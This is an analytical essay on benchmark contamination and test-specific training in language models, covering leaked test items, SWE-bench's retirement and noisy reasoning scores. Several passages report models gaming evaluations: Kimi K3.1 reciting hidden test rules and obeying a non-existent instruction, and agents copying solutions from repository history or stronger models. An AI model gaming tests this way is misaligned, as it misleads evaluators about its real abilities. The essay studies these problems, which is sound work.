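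The models whose scores dropped could still solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved over half of GSM1k, about as many as a model 25 times its size. This counts against the view that high scores come only from memorised answers.

The team also measured how predictable the GSM8K test items were to each model. The more predictable they were, the further a model's score tended to drop on the new problems, but the correlation was only 0.36. Contamination is neither necessary nor sufficient for a drop on a replica. The items were very predictable to Llemma, a mathematical model with public training data, and its developers had found a few of them in that data, yet its score hardly dropped. The items were relatively unpredictable to one of the models whose scores dropped most. Its developers had trained it with a second model that judged solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect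 that information about GSM8K solutions leaked through this second model.

These results describe models from 2024 on an easy test. GSM1k also can't detect inflation that affects both tests equally, such as from training on many similar word problems.

### Base models that recite the test

Qin, Xie and colleagues published much more direct evidence in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026). They studied four base models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Tencent's Hy3-preview, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, let it answer, and then prevented it from stopping. A base model will then write more questions and answers in the same format. The researchers checked whether these were real items from the same benchmark.

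This avoids the main weakness of ordinary continuation tests, because no part of the recited item is in the prompt. The researchers also counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For a programming problem, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so another working program didn't count.

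They applied the test to 20 benchmarks. The table gives the share of items each model recited on four of these benchmarks. HumanEval contains 164 short programming problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MATH-500 has competition mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
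| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in their original order, including the benchmark's misspelling of "example" as "examble". It is hard to see how a model could do this without training on the test file or a copy of it. Baidu may not have included the file on purpose, since a bulk download of public code could easily contain it.

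The zeros for MATH-500 are weaker evidence than the high numbers. As Qin and colleagues say, a zero means only that their method found nothing. MATH-500 was selected from a larger set of problems, so a model that reproduced the original set in order would mostly output problems outside the 500. Other researchers, using a different method, found signs that MATH-500 was in the training data of some of Alibaba's Qwen models.

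The method can also give false matches. All four models seemed to recite 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning about ambiguous sentences. But the sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model shown one can often produce the other. Qin and colleagues don't count these matches as evidence of leakage.

### How many points were the leaked items worth?

To estimate the effect on scores, Qin and colleagues marked every leaked item wrong, even if the model had answered it correctly, and kept it in the total. They call the result an Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average across the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2%, the highest of the four models, to 68.6%, the lowest. MiMo's average fell by 5.0 points, DeepSeek's by 1.5 and Hy3's by 1.3.

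Marking every leaked item wrong overcorrects for contamination, because it assumes that the model would have failed all of those items if it hadn't seen them. Suppose that a model could solve 60% of a test without having seen any of it, that 30% of the items leaked, and that it gets 95% of the leaked items right. Its score is 0.30 × 95% plus 0.70 × 60%, which is 70.5%, so contamination has added 10.5 points. Marking all the leaked items wrong cuts the score to 42%, which is 18 points below the model's real ability.

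Accuracy on the items that did not leak is a better estimate. In the example, it is 42 out of 70, or 60%, which is exactly right. The published figures allow the same calculation for ERNIE.

| Benchmark | Reported score | Leaked items marked wrong | Accuracy on leaked items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% | 100% (6 items) |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 92% | about 86% |
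| GPQA | 59.2% | 32.8% | about 76% | about 50% |

On GSM8K, ERNIE did nearly as well on the problems it hadn't recited as on those it had. This suggests that contamination added only about 5 points, even though 80% of the test had leaked. On GPQA, contamination may have added 9 points. The three other models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on GPQA, so ERNIE's lead there disappears when only the unrecited questions count. On HumanEval, only six unrecited problems remain, which is too few for a useful estimate.

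Repeating the calculation for all 20 benchmarks gives ERNIE an average of about 84%, which would keep it in first place. This figure is probably too high, because ERNIE may have trained on many items it didn't reproduce perfectly, which would inflate its accuracy on those too. On HumanEval+, which reuses HumanEval's problems, ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions, but the strict rule counted only 6.1% as leaked because it also required a match with that version's reference solution. The 68.6% and the 84% are therefore better read as low and high estimates of ERNIE's score without contamination. The published data show beyond reasonable doubt that the test items leaked, but they don't show whether ERNIE would have ranked first without the leak.

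Test questions leaked into a base model's training data also affect later research. Baidu's release page, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), offers the model as "a clean research baseline" for comparing training methods. Baidu uses "clean" to mean that the model has had no training after the first stage. Anyone who measured a new method by ERNIE's improvement on GSM8K would have trouble telling better reasoning from better recall of what the model had already memorised.

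### A model that knew the hidden rules

Qin and colleagues also looked for leaks in a finished model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. They repeated an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker on Terminal-Bench, where a model does tasks by running commands on a computer and hidden tests check the result. Schaeffer and Räuker had found that in 23% of attempts, K3.1's output included rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. This never happened with its predecessor, K3. When they edited a task so that it contradicted such a rule, K3.1 still applied the original rule.

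One task in the repeat experiment is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go, but when the researchers prompted K3.1 to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. K3.1 listed hidden rules for 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 did for 6. When the models were working on tasks without that prompt, K3.1 stated hidden rules in 9 of 63 cases and K3 in one.

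A language model judged what counted as a hidden rule, and some rules can be guessed, such as vocal ranges, which are in any harmony textbook. It is harder for guessing to explain the difference between the two models or K3.1's continued use of rules that the task now contradicted. Qin and colleagues also report that K3.1 scored much lower on MaxxBench, a set of altered coding tasks, but practice on similar tasks could cause such a drop even if no test had leaked.

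The study doesn't show how many Terminal-Bench points K3.1 gained this way, but it does describe a case in which a remembered rule replaced reasoning. While analysing some measurements, K3.1 considered a further correction to its result and had a physical reason for making it. It decided against the correction, writing that the instructions forbade it. The instructions contained no such rule, but the hidden test accepted the uncorrected value.

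### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the most prominent benchmark that a developer has abandoned over contamination. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that experts had checked. A model gets a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. For about 18 months, companies routinely reported scores on it when they launched models.

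On 23 February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop using SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the tests were faulty. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the bug report, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

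The 59.4% applies only to tasks OpenAI chose because models tended to fail them. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If an honest programmer couldn't pass any of them, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score had by then reached 80.9%, which left little room for better models to score higher.

Faulty tests normally make models look worse than they are. When combined with contamination, they can make models look better, because a model that has memorised the original fix can meet requirements that the task description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had memorised the setting from a later version of the software. If all 31 successes depended on memorisation,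 they added about 6 points to its score.

OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. It found strong signs of contamination in all three:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a short piece of the description.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to give details of the description and the fix, word for word.
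- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment there exactly.

The Claude example is the weakest because the comment was part of the old code, which any model attempting the task can read. OpenAI also doesn't say what share of the tasks each model could recall. Its conclusion that higher scores "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark" is plausible, but the post doesn't contain the numbers needed to check it.

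### How the replacement fared

OpenAI recommended that developers instead report scores on SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer and harder tasks made by Scale AI. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

The recommendation lasted less than five months. In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another test, DeepSWE, in its index of coding tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied the correct solution from the project's stored history of changes. Such copying inflates a score just as contamination does, but it is a different problem, because the answer was available during the test and didn't have to be in the training data. With DeepSWE in the index, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points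 to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. Leading models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be between 66% and 73%, so the best models must have passed some. A minority of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, which helps to explain this. Lucky guesses, memory and copying could explain the rest.

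Landgrebe and Smith cite the gap between scores of about 23% on SWE-bench Pro and over 70% on the older test as a sign of how much contamination had helped, though they acknowledge that the new tasks were harder. That gap has since disappeared, which weakens their argument. However, the rise to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro isn't a reliable measure of progress either, given the copying and the broken tasks.

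OpenAI didn't name a third benchmark. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish the results of audits and leak checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. With that second score, readers wouldn't have to work out accuracy on unleaked items themselves, as they must for ERNIE.

### An audit that damaged the questions

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, tried to detect contamination without access to training data or probabilities. One copy of a model passed on a question in full, and another copy had to answer from that message alone. In the damaged condition, between one and nine copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material, and the answering copy received all their versions together. The researchers reasoned that damage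 shouldn't improve a model's score on a clean test, so any improvement probably meant the fragments were triggering a memory of the original question.

The test covered 12 models and 100 multiple-choice questions. With one to six damaged versions, between four and seven models beat their own scores on the intact questions. With eight versions, ten models did. With nine, the models together changed 180 wrong answers to right ones and 116 right answers to wrong ones, an average gain of about 5 points. Qwen3-Next-80B beat its score on the intact questions in all nine conditions, while DeepSeek-Chat did so in only one.

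This is weak evidence of contamination. If the damage made no difference, about half of the models would come out ahead by luck, which is roughly what happened with up to six versions. The larger gains with eight or nine have a simpler explanation. Each copy deleted something different, so together the versions may have contained the whole question, expressed in several ways. The intact question went through only one copy, which may have passed it on badly. Song and colleagues recognise that versions can complement each other but assume the effect is small. They could have tested this with newly written questions, which no model can remember, so any improvement from damaging them would need another explanation.

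### Which scores does contamination inflate most?

How much of a test a model can recite varies widely by developer. On GSM8K, ERNIE recited 80% of the items and DeepSeek's model recited less than 1%. But a developer's past models are not a reliable guide to its next one, as the difference between Kimi K3 and K3.1 shows.

The age of a test matters less consistently. HumanEval and GSM8K both date from 2021 and leaked heavily into at least one model, while the newer SuperGPQA hardly leaked. Yet the four base models reproduced no complete items from HellaSwag or PIQA, which are older still, and ERNIE reproduced a third of GPQA, which is more recent. An older test has had more time to spread, but leakage depends on whether the test's file got into a given model's training data.

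The clearest evidence comes from base models that anyone can download. Nobody can run the same check on the leading commercial models, because their developers don't release the base versions. GSM1k suggests that strong models gain little from contamination on easy tests, where they would get most items right anyway. For example, a model that would score 90% without any leaks gains only 1.5 points if 30% of the items leak and it gets 95% of those right.

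The same leak would raise a model's score to 32% on a test where it would have scored 5% without the leak. Contamination can therefore inflate scores most on very hard tests, which developers like to cite as evidence of advanced reasoning. Replicas of these tests are also the hardest to write, because experts must produce the new problems and judge whether they are as difficult as the old ones.

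## Is practising for a test the same as inflating the score?

Developers can also raise a score by training the model on material that resembles the test, without including any test items. Contamination can't explain such a gain, because the model is solving problems it has never seen. A critic can still object that the score overstates the model's ability, and the developer can reply that the model has simply learned something.

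Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2025) named the practice "training on the test task" and measured its effect. The term covers any use of knowledge about a test during training, short of using the test items themselves. Some developers mix questions and answers into the text for the first stage of training, and others rewrite ordinary documents to look more like test questions. More subtly, the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 tried several mixtures of training text and kept the one that gave the best benchmark scores. The researchers don't regard any of this as cheating and call it acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

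### Giving every model the same preparation

They compared 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They divided the models at November 2023 because developers' reports began to mention these training practices around then.

Models trained with more compute, meaning more arithmetic operations, generally score higher, so the comparison had to allow for that. The researchers estimated each model's compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of word fragments it was trained on. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

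A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is its compute and r is the score it would get by guessing. c is the value of log C at which scores start to rise above guessing, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

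The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Afterwards the newer models' lead was 0.5 points on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved a great deal, often after starting no better than guessing, while the newer ones had improved little. One would expect this if the newer models had already practised.

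In another experiment, the researchers tested whether practice alone could create such a lead. They used only older models and trained a copy of each on the practice material. The trained copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the researchers then trained both groups further on the same material, the gap shrank to 0.6 points.

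Real differences between models remained visible after so much extra training. The scores still depended on compute, and the equation fitted them better than before. A model with more compute kept its advantage, and only the advantage of being newer disappeared.

### Knowing the answer and picking the letter

MMLU normally lists four lettered options and asks the model to pick one. Cloze format leaves the options out of the prompt. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran MMLU in this format, the newer models' lead fell from about 7 points to less than 1.

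The researchers also made the reverse change to two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use cloze format. In that format, the newer and older models differed by about 1 point or less. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorised questions would not easily explain a lead that depends on the format. The newer models seem mostly to have become better at multiple-choice questions, without knowing much more.

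This matters less directly for reasoning, because MMLU mainly tests knowledge. The same check isn't possible on GSM8K, which has no lettered options, so contamination may account for some of the newer models' lead. It is also less clear what models learn from the practice. After 600,000 mathematics examples, a model may have learned only how to set out a solution and end with a number, or it may have become better at arithmetic word problems. Either would raise its score, and giving every model the same preparation doesn't show which one happened.

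### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

The same experiments are also relevant to emergence, the observation that models may do no better than guessing on a task until they reach a certain scale, and then improve sharply. Emergence attracted attention partly because it would make it hard to predict large models' abilities from those of small ones.

On MMLU, the older models started to do better than guessing at about 10²² operations of compute, the level of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After practising on 64,000 questions, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the level of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. A straight line relating scores to the logarithm of compute also fitted the results better, explaining 63% of the variation in scores before practice and 95% after.

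An earlier explanation was that emergence is an artefact of all-or-nothing marking, which hides gradual improvement. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried a measure based on the probability the model gives to each option, and the sudden rise on MMLU remained. So, at least on this test, much of the apparent jump arose because smaller models hadn't learned to handle the format.

### Were the newer scores too high or the older ones too low?

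The original test may have underestimated the older models. This would explain the data at least as well as inflated scores for the newer models, because extra practice raised the older models' scores but hardly changed the newer ones'. Before this practice, Pythia models scored no better than guessing, and making them larger seemed to bring no benefit. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models, whose developers had included instruction data in the first stage of training, looked much better. After equal preparation, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 had much the same scores for the same compute.

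On this reading, a newer model's score could be accurate as an outcome claim, but it would be a mistake to claim that the model had overtaken its predecessors. The researchers measured progress since November 2023 by how much newer models had raised the best score available at each level of compute. When all the models had equal preparation, this improvement fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

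These figures measure only progress per unit of compute. Developers also built models with much more compute, and the resulting gains remained when models had equal preparation for the test. Another gain was that small models caught up with large ones. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train but has nearly nine times as many parameters and costs far more to run.

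### Do rankings agree after equal preparation?

If unequal practice distorts comparisons, then removing it should make benchmarks agree more about which models are best. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this prediction on a larger scale in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that come with their own training questions. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy on the benchmark it was trained for.

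They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 without preparation to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, that means two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

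The extra training might have created this agreement by making the models more alike. To check, the researchers measured how well each model predicted new text from 2025, such as Wikipedia articles, before that training. For base models, the resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after the training, with an average tau of 0.78. Since the text ranking came from models that had not yet had the extra training, the training probably revealed a difference that already existed.

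The researchers acknowledge that equal preparation has practical limits. Some companies don't easily allow outsiders to train their models, and many benchmarks no longer come with training questions. This makes the method hardest to apply to many of the commercial models whose scores appear in announcements. It also measures how good a model could become after preparation, so the ordinary score is more relevant to someone who will use the model exactly as sold.

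### Equal preparation for reasoning models

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried the idea on models trained specifically to reason. They first showed that one small mathematical model's score on the competition problems of MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on where its 1,000 training examples came from. Two teams could therefore each prepare all models equally but reach different conclusions because they used different examples.

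Wang and Heckel's alternative uses no separate practice set. The model first does reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it what kind of output the test requires. It then makes many attempts at each of the benchmark's own questions, and training rewards it for the answer it gives most often, whether or not that answer is right. To check that the model wasn't just adapting to those questions, they trained it on half of MATH-500 and tested it on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly equal.

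They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, and to several versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning. Those teams had reported an average lead of 27 points over the base model. After equal preparation, the lead almost vanished, and the base model overtook several versions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model's worked solutions, kept a consistent advantage. Wang and Heckel found a similar pattern with Llama models.

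They conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. This goes a little further than the evidence. The equalising step is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so the base model may have learned during it whatever the other versions had learned earlier. Qwen models are also an awkward choice because some may have been trained on MATH-500, and a base model that had seen the answers might catch up easily. The experiment does show that a 27-point lead over an unprepared base model is very weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

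### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, who took part in both of his group's studies, does not oppose benchmarks. In an interview, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them badly broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. His book from the same year, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, addresses the same question.

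Part of his answer is that rankings can be reliable even when scores are not. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. When researchers tested models on newly collected photographs, the models' accuracy often changed, but the better models usually remained better. A reliable ranking is enough for a field trying to choose between methods.

Benchmark rankings became less reliable with language models because each developer chooses its own training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than impose a ban that would have been hard to police, and athletes came to see it as a good way to train. The analogy works well for comparing models, but altitude training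 also made the runners fitter. Whether practising for a benchmark similarly improves a language model has to be tested.

### Does practice carry over?

A defender of practice can argue that a model that has learned to solve new problems of some kind has learned something, which is the purpose of training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) offers some support for this view. It describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and trains models on the closest ones. The researchers took their examples only from the benchmarks' training sets and removed material that overlapped with the tests. Targeting one benchmark produced specialists, while targeting a varied set produced more broadly useful models.

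By contrast, *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, reports on models that developers had optimised for a narrow target, the collection of real bug reports in SWE-bench. These models improved little or not at all on the researchers' own coding tasks or on another coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench. Practice on one kind of task involving Django, a tool for building websites, didn't help with other kinds either.

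These results are compatible, since what carries over may depend on how varied the practice is. They also suggest that practising for a dozen different benchmarks could produce a better model than concentrating on the most famous.

Practice can also teach a model something other than what the test's name suggests. shash42's blog post *What does your benchmark actually measure?* argues that a benchmark measures "the simplest way to improve scores on it". The wrong options in a multiple-choice test, for example, may look artificial enough for a model to spot the right one without reading the question. MMMU Pro is supposed to test whether models understand images, but a program can answer at least half of it without the images. A model can learn such a shortcut even if no test questions have leaked. If one model uses it more than another, the comparison between them is wrong even if both developers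 behaved honestly.

The post suggests that benchmark makers train a model on similar questions before release and look at what it still can't do. For PostTrainBench, which gives AI agents ten hours to improve a small model, the author finds that a large part of success comes from finding a stronger model's solutions online and training the small model to copy them. Finding those solutions is a useful skill, but people had been reading the scores as progress towards AI systems that improve themselves, and the strongest systems would have no stronger model to copy.

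Whether practice inflates a score depends on what the score is used to claim. Like Sutskever's student who practised for 10,000 hours, a model can earn a score that is accurate for the practised kind of problem but overstates its wider ability. The score is also a poor basis for comparison with a rival that hasn't practised, even if the whole gain is real. Suppose model A scores 75% after thorough practice and model B scores 70% after none. If the same practice would raise B to 85%, B is the better model to build on, even though A is the better choice today for this kind of problem.

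### Small changes to familiar tasks

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, tests whether the benefits of practice carry over to altered tasks. It is a modified version of DeepSWE, a benchmark in which agents change existing software. According to Epoch AI, a research group, DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model couldn't have read them there. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the solutions and tests to match. Many agents' scores fell sharply.

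*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication that ran two models on the original and altered tasks using the same software. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% at the altered ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. Each original task was attempted four times and each altered one twice, so luck is unlikely to explain drops this large, though it could easily explain the difference between the two drops.

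The study treats the drops as a sign that the models had become too closely fitted to the benchmark. That is plausible, but the altered tasks may also be harder. The replication didn't include a model known to have had no practice for DeepSWE, which would have shown how much of the drop comes from difficulty alone. A leak would also produce a drop, since a remembered solution fails when the requirements change. A leak is a real possibility for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had stated hidden rules from another benchmark. Both models still solved over 60% of the altered tasks, so most of their success didn't depend on the exact original wording.

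### A harder edition of the same test

FrontierCode provides a different kind of check, because its publisher, Cognition, replaced it with a harder edition and published results for the same eight models on both. Cognition also makes the coding agent Devin. Experienced open-source programmers wrote the tasks from projects they maintain, along with criteria for whether they would accept a solution. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, the prompts are deliberately short, a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the model has to work out what the maintainer wants.

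Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the new edition's reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than the previous edition's. The tasks also have 43% more blocking criteria, and a solution that fails any one of these scores zero. Every model was therefore bound to score lower, so we can learn little from the average fall of 20 points. The differences between developers are more informative.

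| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

All eight models scored within 11 points of each other on the old edition, but their scores were spread over 28 points on the new one. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models kept at least four-fifths of their old scores, while Meta's Muse Wonder kept about half and Moonshot's Kimi K3 kept two-fifths.

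One possible explanation is that some developers had practised for tasks like those in version 1.1, which brought their models close to the leaders there but not on unfamiliar tasks. Results on DeepSWE fit this explanation. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a competing model, lists DeepSWE scores of 73.9% for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 74.2% for Opus 5.5, whereas Opus scored more than twice as high as DeepSeek's model on FrontierCode 2.0. But the two benchmarks also have different requirements, and DeepSeek's model may be worse at guessing what a maintainer wants.

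Adding more blocking criteria could also spread out the models' scores without anyone having practised, but a rough calculation suggests that the number of criteria alone wasn't responsible. If a model's score were just its chance of meeting every blocking criterion, and the new criteria were like the old ones, then having 43% more of them would take Opus 5.5 from 54.6% to about 42% and Muse Wonder from 47.0% to about 34%. The gap between them would hardly change, but it actually grew from 8 points to 21. So the new tasks must require something that the leading models do better, or that the others could do only on the older kind of task.

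Cognition points to thoroughness as an explanation for the pattern. The new criteria give more weight to requirements that the prompt doesn't state, such as fixing the same bug in a second place. If Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are more thorough, the pattern reflects a real difference in ability that version 1.1 was too easy to reveal. The published scores can't distinguish this from practice. Testing the models on new tasks as difficult as those in version 1.1 could, because only models that had practised specifically for version 1.1 should do worse on the new tasks than on the old ones.

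Cognition, the publisher, is unlikely to have designed the new edition to flatter its own product. SWE-2, which appears to be Cognition's model, fell from third place to sixth, with nearly the largest drop in the table. Such a fall might even be expected if Cognition had developed SWE-2 with the old edition in mind. Cognition has an interest in a test that shows plenty of room for improvement, but this gives it no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over Meta. Marie blames much of the confusion over coding scores on differences between companies' set-ups, but these are a less likely cause here because Cognition reported all the results. Its software may still suit some models better than others.

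### Scores that rise together

Defenders of benchmarks can point out that a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Epoch AI's capabilities index depends on this pattern because it combines results from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern across their 56 benchmarks.

In their study of equal preparation, Zhang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which computes a single number for each model that accounts for as much of the variation in benchmark scores as possible. Without any preparation, this common factor accounted for 70% of the variation across the 24 benchmarks. With equal preparation, it accounted for 86%, and for 93% among Qwen models alone. Models trained with more compute scored higher on this factor.

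This is good evidence that not every high score comes from coaching for one particular test. The rise from 70% to 86% also suggests that unequal preparation caused some of the apparent special strengths and weaknesses.

However, a common factor can't rule out inflated scores. If every developer's practice added 10 points to every score, the correlations between benchmarks would be the same. It also can't show that a particular model's scores are sound, because a general tendency allows exceptions, and DeepSeek's near-tie with Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE may be one. The factor may also be something other than reasoning, since larger models also know more and follow instructions better.

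It is harder to tell whether the common factor itself comes from preparing models for all the popular benchmarks at once, which would also raise any index built from them. If such preparation accounted for most of the factor, giving every model the same preparation should have weakened it, but Zhang and colleagues found that it became stronger. However, their models all date from before 2025 and are small by current standards. Nobody outside the companies has been able to repeat the experiment on the models at the top of the index.

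## Were the gains from reinforcement learning gains in reasoning?

In 2025 many papers reported that a new form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) had made a small open model better at reasoning. Often the only evidence was a higher score on a few mathematics benchmarks. Wang and Heckel showed that a base model could nearly catch up after equal preparation, which is one reason to doubt such claims. A more basic problem is that some of the reported gains disappeared when others repeated the measurements.

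### Luck on a 30-question exam

Many of these papers relied on AIME 2024, a 30-question exam in which each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each question, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the error due to luck) is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30), or about 9 points. Such a model will usually score between 32% and 68%. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 13 points, so luck could easily produce a 10-point gain.

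Real models' scores vary less than this from run to run, because the models nearly always solve some questions and nearly never solve others. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices. They report that scores varied by 5 to 15 points, and varied most on the shortest exams.

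They recommend averaging at least ten runs. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the average is uncertain by only about 1.5 points. But extra runs can't correct for the choice of questions. As an estimate of the model's performance on exams of this kind, the average is still uncertain by nearly 7 points. Part of that error cancels when two models are compared on the same questions.

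Other details of the set-up mattered about as much as the seed. Changing the temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely words, changed scores by up to 15 points. Changing a related setting that excludes the least likely words changed them by up to 8. Running the same model on different computers changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. When the testing program was switched for another, one model's score stayed at 26.6% but another's fell from 22.2% to 17.7%. Since the papers used different settings, a new model could score higher than an older one for reasons unrelated to its training.

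### Which gains survived a rerun

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models on six benchmarks with one standard set-up, using the best settings they could find for each model. The table gives some of the results. Each starting model is listed above the models that other teams trained from it with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
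| **R1-Distill-1.5B (start)** | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start)** | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the rerun showed no significant improvement. STILL-3's six-point lead on AIME 2024 is larger than chance variation between runs would usually produce, but its lead on AIME 2025 was less than two points. Of the models built on R1-Distill-1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the benchmarks.

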